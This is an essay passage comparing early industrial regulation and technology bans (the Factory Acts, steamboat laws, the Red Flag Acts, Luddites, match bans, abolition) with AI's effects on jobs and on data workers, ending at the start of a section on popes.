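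AI companies describe the same kind of problem when they say they would slow down if their rivals did. Some of the mill owners wanted Parliament to solve it. In 1831 the larger manufacturers supported a rule that required any owner whose mill ran at night to prove that nobody under age had been working. Members of the 1833 commission noted, somewhat cynically, that the manufacturers who most wanted inspectors were those who hoped to reduce their rivals' hours to match their own.

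Savage Minds' *AI Regulation and the Intelligence Curse* recounts examples from Karl Marx's *Capital* of manufacturers who wanted their competitors held to the same rules. Owners who obeyed the 1833 Act petitioned Parliament against the "immoral competition" of those who did not. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire asked for a law because competition prevented them from limiting child labour voluntarily.

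Friedrich Engels was more suspicious of their motives. He wrote in 1892 that the Ten Hours Act and similar laws had favoured the "giant-capitalist" over smaller competitors, and that manufacturers who once hated the Factory Acts had come to accept them. The economist Howard Marvel similarly argued in 1977 that owners of steam-powered mills supported the 1833 Act because it would do more harm to owners of water-powered mills, who needed long days when the river was high to make up for days when it was low. The Act let water mills recover only three hours of lost time a week.

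Both explanations can be true, since a law can protect children and also help the firms that find it easiest to obey. But these owners were not the main force behind the Acts. Savage Minds points out that Engels himself gave most of the credit to pressure from workers and their allies. In July 1833 at least 100,000 people met on a moor near Bradford to demand a ten-hour day. Many were men who hoped that if Parliament sent the children home after ten hours, the mill would have to stop for everyone.

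### What made child labour decline?

In a 1980 article, the economist Clark Nardinelli argued that the Factory Acts mostly sped up a long decline in child labour in the mills that was already under way. He gave more weight to better spinning machinery, which needed fewer small assistants, and to men's rising pay, which let more parents manage without their children's wages.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Factory Acts* explains that he described the 1833 Act as in effect a tax on child labour, since it limited children's hours and added the cost of schooling. The limit alone was a considerable burden, because an employer now needed three children working eight hours each to keep two places filled for twelve hours. All three also needed certificates and school vouchers.

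The decline in the employment of the youngest children is some evidence for Nardinelli's view. In 1819 a former overlooker estimated that about a fifth or a sixth of the workers in the mills he knew were under nine. By 1833, according to UK Parliament's history of the Acts, few children that young still worked in factories. Parliament had banned them from cotton mills in 1819, but magistrates hardly enforced the ban, so other causes probably explain most of the decline. But the overlooker was only one witness, and some employers may have obeyed the ban without being forced to.

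Other historians give the law more credit. Hutchins and Harrison regard the creation of inspectors as the turning point and cite evidence that the 1833 Act made a difference. Employers complained that they could not find enough children to work in shifts, and wanted children old enough to work a full day instead. The weekly pay of these older children reportedly rose from 2 shillings and 2 pence to 4 shillings and 8 pence. If new machines had been the main cause of the change, employers would have wanted fewer assistants, and pay would probably not have doubled.

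The official counts of cotton workers do not fully support either side.

| Year | Share of cotton workers under 13 |
|---|---|
| 1835 | 13% |
| 1838 | 5% |
| 1850 | 5% |
| 1862 | 9% |
| 1874 | 14% |

The share fell by more than half in the three years when the strictest limits came into force. Neither machines nor wages changed enough to explain such a fast fall. Some of the fall was probably false, since many eleven-year-olds had certificates saying they were thirteen. The share then rose for more than twenty years, although machines improved and wages grew. The 1844 Act is one likely reason, because it let children start at eight and let mills employ one group of them in the morning and another in the afternoon.

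The Acts also cannot explain much of the fall in child labour outside the mills. Most working children had jobs on farms, in homes or in small workshops, and the Acts covered little besides textiles until the 1860s. According to the census, 37% of boys aged 10 to 14 had jobs in both 1851 and 1861, 32% in 1871 and 23% in 1881. The census missed many working children, but its figures are still a guide to when child labour fell. The largest fall came in the decade after 1870, when local authorities gained the power to make children go to school. Higher wages made it easier for families to obey.

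Nardinelli is therefore probably right that the Factory Acts did not end child labour by themselves. The evidence is much stronger that they shortened the working day. Better machines gave owners a reason to run their mills for longer, since expensive machines earned nothing while idle. Yet the usual mill day in Manchester, including meals, fell from about 14 hours in 1825 to 12 after 1850.

### How the United States made steamboats safer

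American steamboats endangered their passengers and anyone nearby. On 25 April 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded as the steamboat left Cincinnati. About 150 of the 260 to 280 people on board were killed or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law within three months.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* that the law failed for much the same reasons as the first Factory Acts. Inspectors had to confirm that boilers were safe and that a boat carried suitable lifeboats, but Congress did not define either requirement. Local judges chose the inspectors. They knew little about boilers, and most people who did worked in the steamboat business, which disqualified them. Standards therefore varied from place to place.

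In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River after racing another steamboat. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. A court acquitted the surviving officers of manslaughter. Lindsey infers from this that the boat had a licence, and so that an inspector must have thought two lifeboats were enough.

Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later. It listed the materials that builders could use for boilers, required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure, and set the number of lifeboats and life preservers. Pilots and engineers needed licences for the first time. Steamboats became safer, but local officials still carried out the inspections, and some were careless or corrupt.

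The worst disaster came in April 1865, when the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people on board, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,700 people probably died. The crew had persuaded a boilermaker to patch a damaged boiler instead of repairing it properly, and the boat was carrying far more people than it was designed for. The voyage was unusual because the army was hurrying to send soldiers home at the end of a war, but the 1852 law already forbade using such a boiler, and nobody had stopped the boat.

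In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service. Its inspectors had to meet the same standards everywhere. They could limit the number of passengers, license captains as well as engineers, and investigate accidents. Central inspection was a great improvement on what came before, but it still depended on inspectors doing their job. In 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York, killing about 1,000 people, a few weeks after an inspector from the service had approved it. Its life preservers were rotten and its fire hoses burst. Lindsey's conclusion that steamboats did not need another major reform is therefore too generous.

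### The Red Flag Acts

Britain's rules for early road vehicles are the standard example of regulation that held a technology back. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required every self-propelled vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It limited speed to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns.

These rules were more reasonable in 1865 than they sound now. The vehicles were steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, and one MP described machines nine feet wide on roads only twelve feet across. The engines frightened horses and had already killed people. But horse-carriage operators and railway companies also lobbied for strict limits because they did not want the competition. Another MP objected that a slow engine would block traffic for longer, and suggested that in London ten miles an hour might be better than two.

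Parliament's worst mistake was to apply the same rules to every vehicle that did not use animal power, whatever its size. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built light petrol cars in Germany in the 1880s, but in Britain such a car had to travel at walking pace behind a person on foot. Parliament had dropped the flag in 1878, but it kept the walker and the speed limits until 1896, when it raised the limit for light vehicles to 14 miles an hour. Parliament took 31 years to correct a rule that was too strict, almost as long as Congress took to correct its weak steamboat law.

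Many writers have blamed the Acts for Britain's late start in making cars. Lindsey repeats the charge but says in a footnote that proving it is beyond the scope of the article. The Acts must have discouraged British inventors, since few people would pay for a car that was slower than a horse. They may also have prevented improvements to steam vehicles in the 1870s, though nobody can now measure that loss. But the first practical petrol cars appeared only about ten years before Parliament changed the law, so the Acts cannot have delayed those cars by much more than that. Britain later caught up, and by the 1930s it was making more cars than any other country in Europe.

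## What happened when people tried to stop machines or ban parts of industry?

Society regulated the cotton mills without halting them, but governments did try to stop some other machines and practices. Parliament had an old law against one textile machine, an Austrian emperor refused to allow steam railways, and governments later banned several practices that had been normal in mining, farming and manufacturing. Some of these bans failed, and others have lasted more than a century. People who compare AI with the early factories often leave them out when they say that society regulated industry but never halted it.

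### The law against gig mills

In 1551, under Edward VI, Parliament passed an Act "for putting down of Gig Mills". These machines brushed up the loose fibres, or nap, of woven woollen cloth with a rotating drum covered in prickly teasel heads. Workers otherwise did the brushing by hand with teasels, and shearmen then cut the nap level with heavy hand shears.

A statute banned gig mills, but cloth makers in Gloucestershire came to use them anyway. When the machines reached Wiltshire around 1802, people rioted. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, it was unclear whether the new machines were the kind the statute banned.

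The shearmen hired lawyers and asked Parliament to enforce the law. Owners wanted it repealed because a man and a boy with a gig mill could do in about 12 hours what took one man 90 hours or more by hand. Parliament sided with the owners, suspending the old wool laws year by year from 1803 and repealing the ban on gig mills with the *Woollen Manufacture Act 1809*. In 1817 the shearmen of Yorkshire told Parliament that the county's gig mills had increased from 5 to 72 since 1806. They said more than a third of the 3,378 shearmen had no work and most of the others had too little. They may have exaggerated because they were asking for help, but nobody doubted that their trade was dying.

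### What did the Luddites want?

The Luddites, who named themselves after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd, began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. They were stocking knitters, and the knitting frames they broke were of a type more than 200 years old. They objected to employers who cut pay, hired people without an apprenticeship, and used wide frames to make cheap stockings that soon fell apart. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed rates. Within a year they had destroyed about 1,000 frames.

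In 1812 the attacks spread north, where workers did want to stop new machines. Yorkshire shearmen, who had lost their legal protection three years earlier, broke gig mills and mechanical shears, and crowds in Lancashire attacked power looms. In April about 150 men tried to break into Rawfolds Mill near Huddersfield. The owner and a few soldiers fired on them, and two attackers died. Later that month Luddites shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall.

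*Protection of Stocking Frames*, an Act of 1788, punished breaking a stocking frame with 7 to 14 years' transportation to a colony. In 1812 Parliament raised the penalty to death. By that summer the government had stationed about 12,000 soldiers in the affected counties, a larger force than Wellington first took to Portugal to fight the French. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813. The last major attack came in 1816, when Luddites wrecked about 50 lace machines in Loughborough. Seven men were hanged for it, and the factory's owner moved his business to Devon.

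In 1812 the knitters also asked Parliament for a bill against the shoddy stockings and other abuses. The House of Commons passed a weakened version, but the House of Lords rejected it. These Luddites are therefore a poor example of people who wanted to halt a technology, because most of what they wanted would now count as regulation.

### The attacks on threshing machines

Farm labourers used to thresh grain by hand in winter, beating it with flails to separate it from the husks. This work provided up to half of their winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying the machines, and the movement spread across the country under the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) count more than 3,000 incidents, including arson and looting, in 45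 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of those parishes and in 13.6% of the others. The machines may not have caused this difference, since farmers may have bought them in places that were already different, so the researchers also compared soil types. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had not been noticeably calmer before.

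This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, but not of how much they caused. Taken literally, the soil-based estimate implies about 6.5 riots for each of the roughly 600 recorded machines, or about 3,900 riots in total, which is more than took place.

The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which poor families used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they could not repeat the soil test for them.

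The army ended the riots, and judges passed 252 death sentences. The government carried out 19 of them and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. But the riots led many farmers to give up their machines, at least for a time. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that the areas with riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades. The published article leaves this result out, so it deserves less weight. Steam-powered threshing had become common anyway by the later nineteenth century.

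### An emperor against railways

Francis I, who ruled the Habsburg Empire from 1792 to 1835, opposed industry because he feared revolution, according to several historians quoted in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000). He and his officials expected factories to create a large class of urban workers who would take up the ideas of the French Revolution. His government banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 and kept the ban for several years. He also rejected plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country".

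Acemoglu and Robinson think blocking a new technology can be rational for a ruler. The technology may make a country richer but also help other groups take power. Very secure rulers can allow it safely, and rulers who face strong competition have to allow it or lose office. Those in between have the most reason to block it, unless a foreign threat makes falling behind more dangerous. Russia's tsars, for example, built few railways until they lost the Crimean War in 1856.

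Acemoglu and Robinson do not estimate the cost of the Habsburg policy. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that income per person in what is now Austria rose by 53% between 1820 and 1870, compared with 71% in Germany and 87% in Britain. If Austria's income per person had grown as fast as Germany's, it would have been about 12% higher in 1870.

Much of that gap probably had other causes. Acemoglu and Robinson mention serfdom and poor schooling, and the empire also had high mountains and an internal customs border. The policy was also less strict than the emperor's words suggest. A horse-drawn railway opened during his reign, and the first steam line opened in 1837, only two years after Germany's. David Good and John Komlos, who have studied the Habsburg economy, find that industry was growing steadily well before the revolution of 1848, which Acemoglu and Robinson treat as the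 turning point. Francis's policy probably did some harm, but nobody can say with confidence how much.

### Women and children in the mines

In May 1842 a royal commission published a report on coal mines, with drawings of half-dressed women and children dragging carts through low tunnels. Within about three months, Parliament banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground. Lord Ashley, who proposed the law, wanted a minimum age of 13 for boys, but mine owners in the House of Lords had it lowered.

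Owners could replace the women with men, older boys or ponies, and many already had. The women had fewer alternatives than the owners. In eastern Scotland, where they carried coal to the surface on their backs, more than 2,000 lost their jobs without compensation. Some women elsewhere found work sorting coal above ground, usually for less money.

The government appointed a single inspector for the whole country, and some women went on working underground illegally for years, particularly in South Wales and around Wigan. But reformers supported the law, and so did male miners, who did not want to compete with cheaper workers. Parliament later raised the age limit for boys several times. It did not lift the ban on women until 1989, by which time many people saw it as discrimination rather than protection.

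### Should slavery be improved or abolished?

Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, but in the early 1830s owners in British colonies still held about 800,000 people in slavery. Many politicians wanted to make slavery less cruel first and end it later, a policy known as amelioration. In 1823 the government asked the colonies to stop the whipping of women, keep families together, and let enslaved people give evidence in court and buy their freedom.

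Ministers could impose these rules in colonies that London governed directly, such as Trinidad. Slaveholders controlled the elected assemblies of Jamaica and other older colonies, and these assemblies rejected or weakened most of the rules. Even where the rules became law, enforcement depended largely on local officials who were often slaveholders themselves.

The campaigner Elizabeth Heyrick argued for immediate abolition in an 1824 pamphlet, and the main anti-slavery society gradually adopted her view. In December 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled. The authorities killed about 500 of them in the fighting and the executions that followed. The rebellion helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not safely continue.

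The Act of 1833 abolished slavery in most of the empire from August 1834. It gave the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave the enslaved people nothing. Freed people over six had to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for up to six years. Magistrates sent from Britain were supposed to prevent abuse, but planters still had apprentices flogged and put on treadmills. After more protests, the colonies ended apprenticeship in 1838, two years early for most field workers.

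Abolition was expensive because planters had no equally cheap source of labour. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half. By 1917, planters had brought more than 400,000 people from India to the British Caribbean on contracts that tied them to an estate for years, often in terrible conditions. Meanwhile, Cuba and Brazil kept growing sugar with slaves. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the slave trade, including naval patrols and lost business, cost the country about 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years. Britain nevertheless kept slavery illegal, and other countries abolished it later.

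### White phosphorus matches

White phosphorus matches lit on almost any rough surface, but the fumes rotted some match workers' jawbones. Surgeons often had to remove part of the jaw, and some patients died. Frutigen, a poor district in Switzerland, supplied about half of the country's matches. Egli (2025) calculates in *The dark history of Frutigen's match factories* that more than 1% of the match workers there developed the disease each year, or over 10% in ten years.

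Most governments first tried to make match-making safer. They required ventilation, washrooms and dental checks, and some limited the amount of phosphorus in a match. John B. Andrews, who studied the results for the American Bureau of Labor (1910), found that these rules made phossy jaw rarer but did not eliminate it. Employers also hid cases. *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) recounts that the London company Bryant and May failed to report 17 cases and had to pay £25 9s in fines and costs, about 30 shillings a case.

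Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, and Andrews reported that neither country had had a case of phosphorus poisoning in 35 years. The Danish government had reasoned that a ban would burden employers less than more safety rules would, because they could make non-poisonous matches in the same factories.

Switzerland's first ban on white phosphorus matches took effect in January 1881 and lasted less than two years. Factories could make only poor matches without white phosphorus, and Frutigen led the protests against the law. In the 1890s the French state, which had a monopoly on matches and had to compensate sick workers, looked for a better substitute. Its chemists found phosphorus sesquisulphide, which, like white phosphorus, lit on any rough surface. France stopped using white phosphorus soon afterwards, and Switzerland banned it again from July 1900. Egli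 reports that there were no new cases after that.

Foreign competition remained a problem. According to Devlin, Britain had delayed a ban mainly because it feared losing exports. Hansard (1905), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that a draft treaty that year depended on every country's agreement, including Japan's. The following year, seven European countries signed a treaty at Berne without waiting for Japan.

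The treaty's text appears in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention* (1909). Each country promised to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches, and to send the others its laws and its reports on how it applied them. There were no international inspectors, and any country could leave after five years. The import ban protected a country's factories from cheaper poisonous matches at home, but not in export markets.

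Britain refused to sign in 1906 but joined two years later, after its match manufacturers offered to accept a ban if Parliament also kept out foreign white phosphorus matches (Hansard, 1908). British rules had nearly eliminated the disease by then. An opponent of the ban pointed out in the House of Commons that only one of the ten factories using white phosphorus had had any cases in five years. The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, replied that this had taken "great trouble and continual watchfulness", and that stricter rules would cost the industry more than a ban (Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*).

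Britain's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* (Irish Statute Book, 1908) let inspectors take samples from factories for chemical analysis and let the government force patent owners to license safe methods to their competitors. In the United States, *Annotations* (1911) in the journal The Hospital reported that the Diamond Match Company gave up its patent on the substitute for white phosphorus at President Taft's request. Congress then taxed white phosphorus matches so heavily in 1912 that manufacturers stopped making them. *Annotations* (1910), in the same journal, had estimated that safe matches would cost manufacturers at most 5% more.

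Sweden banned white phosphorus matches at home but let its factories export them, and it did not join the treaty until 1920. Japan joined in 1921 and China in 1923. *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists 48 parties and no withdrawals.

### Why did some bans last?

| Ban | Was there a substitute? | Who enforced it? | Did it last? |
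|---|---|---|---|
| Gig mills, 1551 | Hand work, which was much slower | No special officers | Parliament repealed it in 1809 |
| Habsburg limits on factories and steam railways | Workshops and horses | The emperor and his officials | Most had gone by the 1850s |
| Women and young children in mines, 1842 | Men, older boys and ponies | One inspector at first | Yes, until 1989 for women |
| Slavery in the British Empire, 1833 | Free and indentured workers, who cost more | Magistrates, courts and the navy | Yes |
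| White phosphorus matches, Switzerland, 1881 | Matches of poor quality | The Swiss government | No, less than two years |
| White phosphorus matches, Berne, 1906 | Matches that worked as well | Each government at home | Yes |

The two Swiss match bans are the best evidence that a good substitute matters, because both covered the same poison in the same industry and country. The first ban failed when safe matches were poor, and the second held once factories could make better ones. Public opinion and other conditions had also changed by 1900, but the main complaint against the first ban was the quality of the safe matches.

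But a ban could last without a cheap substitute. Abolition held even though it ruined many sugar estates, because the British government was willing to pay for it and had the power to enforce it. Former slaves also had strong reasons to resist a return to slavery. The ban on gig mills was much easier to enforce, since they were large machines in fixed places, but by 1809 Parliament no longer wanted to enforce it.

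Competition from other countries put pressure on several of the bans. The Habsburg rulers could keep factories out only by letting their neighbours become richer and stronger. The match treaty reduced this pressure by closing its members' markets to poisonous matches, and it lasted even though not every major producer supported it at the start.

A clear law also helped. A chemist could test a match for white phosphorus, whereas the owner of a gig mill could argue that the law meant a different machine. These cases are too few to show how much each feature mattered.

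None of the lasting bans closed a whole industry. People went on mining coal, growing sugar and making matches, so one could reasonably call these laws strict regulation. But with both slavery and white phosphorus, governments first spent years on rules that let the practice continue, and they banned it after those rules had failed or had become more trouble than a ban.

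## How far do AI's effects on workers resemble those of early factories?

New machines in early factories ruined some trades, above all handloom weaving, and mill workers worked very long hours in dangerous conditions. AI may be causing some of both kinds of harm. Young Americans are finding it harder to get jobs that AI can partly do, and contractors in Kenya, Ghana and elsewhere earn low pay for sorting violent and sexual material to train software to recognise it.

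### Is AI already taking jobs?

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if the growth of 2005–2019 had continued. The estimate is from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers think the fall is mostly due to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

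The figure of 1.5 million depends on the trend from which it was extrapolated. If white-collar employment would have grown by a tenth of a percentage point less each year after 2019, the figure would be about 230,000 lower. The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on a trend, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. AI is a more plausible explanation for another of their results. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

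In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

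There are some good reasons to suspect that AI caused the declines. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. The researchers suggest that AI is best at written knowledge, which is what graduates bring to a first job, and worse at what people learn from experience.

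But the gap shrinks when the researchers compare young people in jobs that require similar education. This is hard to interpret, because education could be a rival explanation or part of how AI affects hiring. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. There is fairly strong evidence that young people are struggling to enter these occupations, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason.

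Other economists see little effect. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations, reasoning that if AI were replacing people on a large scale, the share of workers in the most at-risk jobs would fall. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab's researchers describe the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as broadly stable. Their October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

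In a US Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms reported that AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0% reported a decrease, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that small and large firms gave similar answers. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes more positive results from a Strada Institute for the Future of Work survey of nearly 1,500 executives. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reduced it. However, growing firms may be more likely both to try AI and to hire, and the percentages count employers rather than jobs.

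These results conflict less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also found no widespread loss of jobs, and total employment in their sample rose by about 6%. If young people in exposed occupations make up 3% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by less than 0.6%, which a national survey could easily miss. The Yale method would also miss a firm that replaced two junior programmers with one senior one, because both are programmers.

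AI's effects on workers so far are not a reliable guide to the next ten years. Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that they have "very little predictive power". He expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades but thinks most of the people affected will find new work. In one scenario he and two colleagues studied, AI keeps 3 million Americans, about 2% of the labour force, out of work at any given time.

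### Are young office workers like the handloom weavers?

The weavers' decline looked very different in the statistics.

| | Handloom cotton weavers, 1806–1820 | Americans aged 22–25 in exposed jobs, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number in work | Rose by about 30% | Fell by about 11% |
| Pay | Fell by 59% | Base pay shows little effect |
| Who lost most | People already in the trade | People trying to get in |

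Merchants paid weavers by the piece, so they could cut the rate whenever other weavers would accept less. The weavers therefore stayed in work but became poor. Modern employers rarely cut salaries but can easily leave vacancies unfilled, so today's losses fall on people who never get the job.

A 23-year-old who cannot find work as a programmer has more alternatives than a 45-year-old weaver had in 1820, and more years to recover. But a bad start still does damage. The economist Philip Oreopoulos and two colleagues found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first than those who graduated in better times, and that the gap took about ten years to close. This is a serious loss, but most weavers never recovered. If firms stop training beginners, they may also run short of experienced staff later.

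The resemblance may become closer. In 1820, power looms wove only a tenth of Britain's cotton cloth, and weavers' pay had further to fall.

### When do machines raise wages?

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book accepting that it could. Acemoglu and Johnson think the power loom probably changed his mind. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while weavers were protesting about their pay, and he must have known how many workers could not earn a living.

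Acemoglu and Johnson's argument depends on the difference between what workers produce on average and what one more worker would add. Suppose ten clerks handle 100 insurance claims a day, and new software lets two clerks handle all of them. Output per clerk has risen from 10 claims to 50, but a third clerk would add nothing, so the company has no reason to hire one. Higher productivity does not raise wages in this case, because employers base hiring and pay on what an extra worker would add.

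Automation can still help workers if it makes a product so cheap that sales rise sharply, or if it creates work in a related trade. Both happened after inventors mechanised spinning. Many former spinners found work in the booming handloom weaving trade, and cotton workers stopped rioting against spinning machines after 1779. Weavers displaced by the power loom had no such alternative, because machines already did most of the spinning and no other industry was growing fast enough to employ them.

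Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks, work that people had not done before. From the 1830s, and especially after 1850, railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and record-keeping. American manufacturers standardised their parts and processes, which gave unskilled workers new technical jobs.

In their view, workers need both new tasks and the power to claim a share of the gains. They take the argument about power from E. P. Thompson, a historian of the English working class, who described how weavers lost control of their working day when they entered the mills. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and the law banned unions until 1824. Mill owners, meanwhile, unofficially agreed not to hire anyone who had left another mill in the area. Between 1806 and 1820, average weekly pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence to 108,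 although output was growing fast. Weavers bore most of this fall, but factory workers' pay rose only from 121 pence to 124, which bought about 10% less because prices had risen.

The timing of later wage growth weakens the argument that wages depended on workers' power. Historians broadly agree that real wages rose steadily from the late 1830s, but unions had no secure legal status until 1871 and most working men could not vote until 1884. Wages began to grow decades before workers had much power, which suggests that demand for labour mattered more. The growth of the railways fits these dates better. Crafts's explanation, that productivity grew slowly while the population grew fast, also accounts for much of the earlier wage stagnation without reference to bargaining. Power probably mattered more for hours and safety, which workers and their allies improved by campaigning for the Factory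 Acts.

So far, the evidence on AI supports the argument about tasks. The Stanford researchers found that employment fell where AI replaces people's work and was flat or rose where it helps them do it, particularly among experienced staff. Acemoglu and Johnson think developers can choose which kind of AI to aim for. They want AI to give workers better information for solving problems, but worry that employers will use it mainly to automate jobs and watch their staff more closely. Software can monitor every employee all day at very little cost, whereas a mill overseer had to be in the room to see who was working.

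### What are conditions like for data workers?

AI companies have created a large amount of new work. Before a model can learn to avoid violent or abusive text, people have to read examples and label them. Others describe images, rate chatbots' answers, or remove forbidden posts from social media. Companies train software on many of these workers' decisions, but few of the workers are employed directly by the companies that use their labels.

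The best-known case is in Kenya. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers at Sama, an OpenAI contractor, had labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture for software that made ChatGPT safer. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, although OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said its fee also had to cover buildings, managers and benefits. Workers told the magazine that they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, but Sama put the number at 70.

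Another group in Nairobi removed posts from Facebook for the same contractor, Sama. In 2023 more than 180 of them sued Meta, Facebook's owner, along with Sama and the firm that took over the work. They alleged, among other things, that the new contractor had refused to hire them. A psychiatrist later examined 144 of them and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all 144, with most cases severe. Because these people had sued and then volunteered to be examined, the result doesn't show how common the disorder is among moderators in general, but it is hard to dismiss as evidence that the work can do serious harm. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators, but Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed the case to go ahead in September 2024.

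Investigations in 2025 found similar problems elsewhere. The Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in April that moderators in Ghana who worked on Meta's platforms earned base pay of about £64 a month and that some had suffered depression and anxiety. The human rights group Equidem interviewed more than 100 data workers and moderators in several countries that year and recorded dozens of cases of psychological harm.

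American data workers earn more but are often poor by local standards. The Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 of them in 2025 and found median pay of $15 an hour for a 29-hour week, or $22,620 a year. The sample was small and a union helped to recruit it, so other data workers may do better. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other professionals to train AI, said the same year that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. A lawyer who dislikes the terms can go back to practising law. This difference supports Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, because AI created new tasks for both groups but only one had the bargaining power to get good pay.

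Data workers are organising to gain more power. More than 150 moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union in 2023, and in April 2025 unions from several countries launched a global alliance of moderators there. In the United States, some people who rate Google's AI answers joined the Alphabet Workers Union. Wired reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, the contractor that employed many of these raters, had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Two filed complaints with the federal labour board. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, not for Google.

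### How close is this to the mills?

The contractor system has a clear parallel in the factories. Adult spinners often hired the children who helped them, so a mill owner could deny responsibility for how long the children worked. Google responded similarly about its raters, and Meta made a similar argument in Kenya. The Kenyan moderators claim that a second contractor shut them out, much as some mill owners refused to hire one another's former workers. In both periods, people who complained risked losing any chance of similar work nearby.

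Working conditions are less alike. Most data workers are adults, and many have been to university. Kenyan moderators worked eight to ten hours a day, compared with 14 in a Manchester mill in 1825. Mills injured workers' hands and lungs, whereas disturbing material causes psychological harm that an inspector cannot see by walking through the building. A law on such harm would need more reliable doctors than those who certified mill children's ages, who were often careless or dishonest.

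Data work is also much easier to move than mill work was. Mill owners threatened to take their trade abroad, but they could not quickly move their buildings and steam engines. In March 2024 the American company Scale AI abruptly closed its Remotasks labelling platform to workers in Kenya, cutting off their income. A country that raises standards alone risks losing the work, and the company that profits from it is usually under another country's laws. Parliament did not have this problem with the mills, because the owners, workers and inspectors were all in Britain.

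The largest difference may be that data workers help to build their own replacements, whereas children who joined broken threads in mills did not train the machines to join them. Wired reported that GlobalLogic appeared to be using the raters' judgements to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

### Two popes on industrial change

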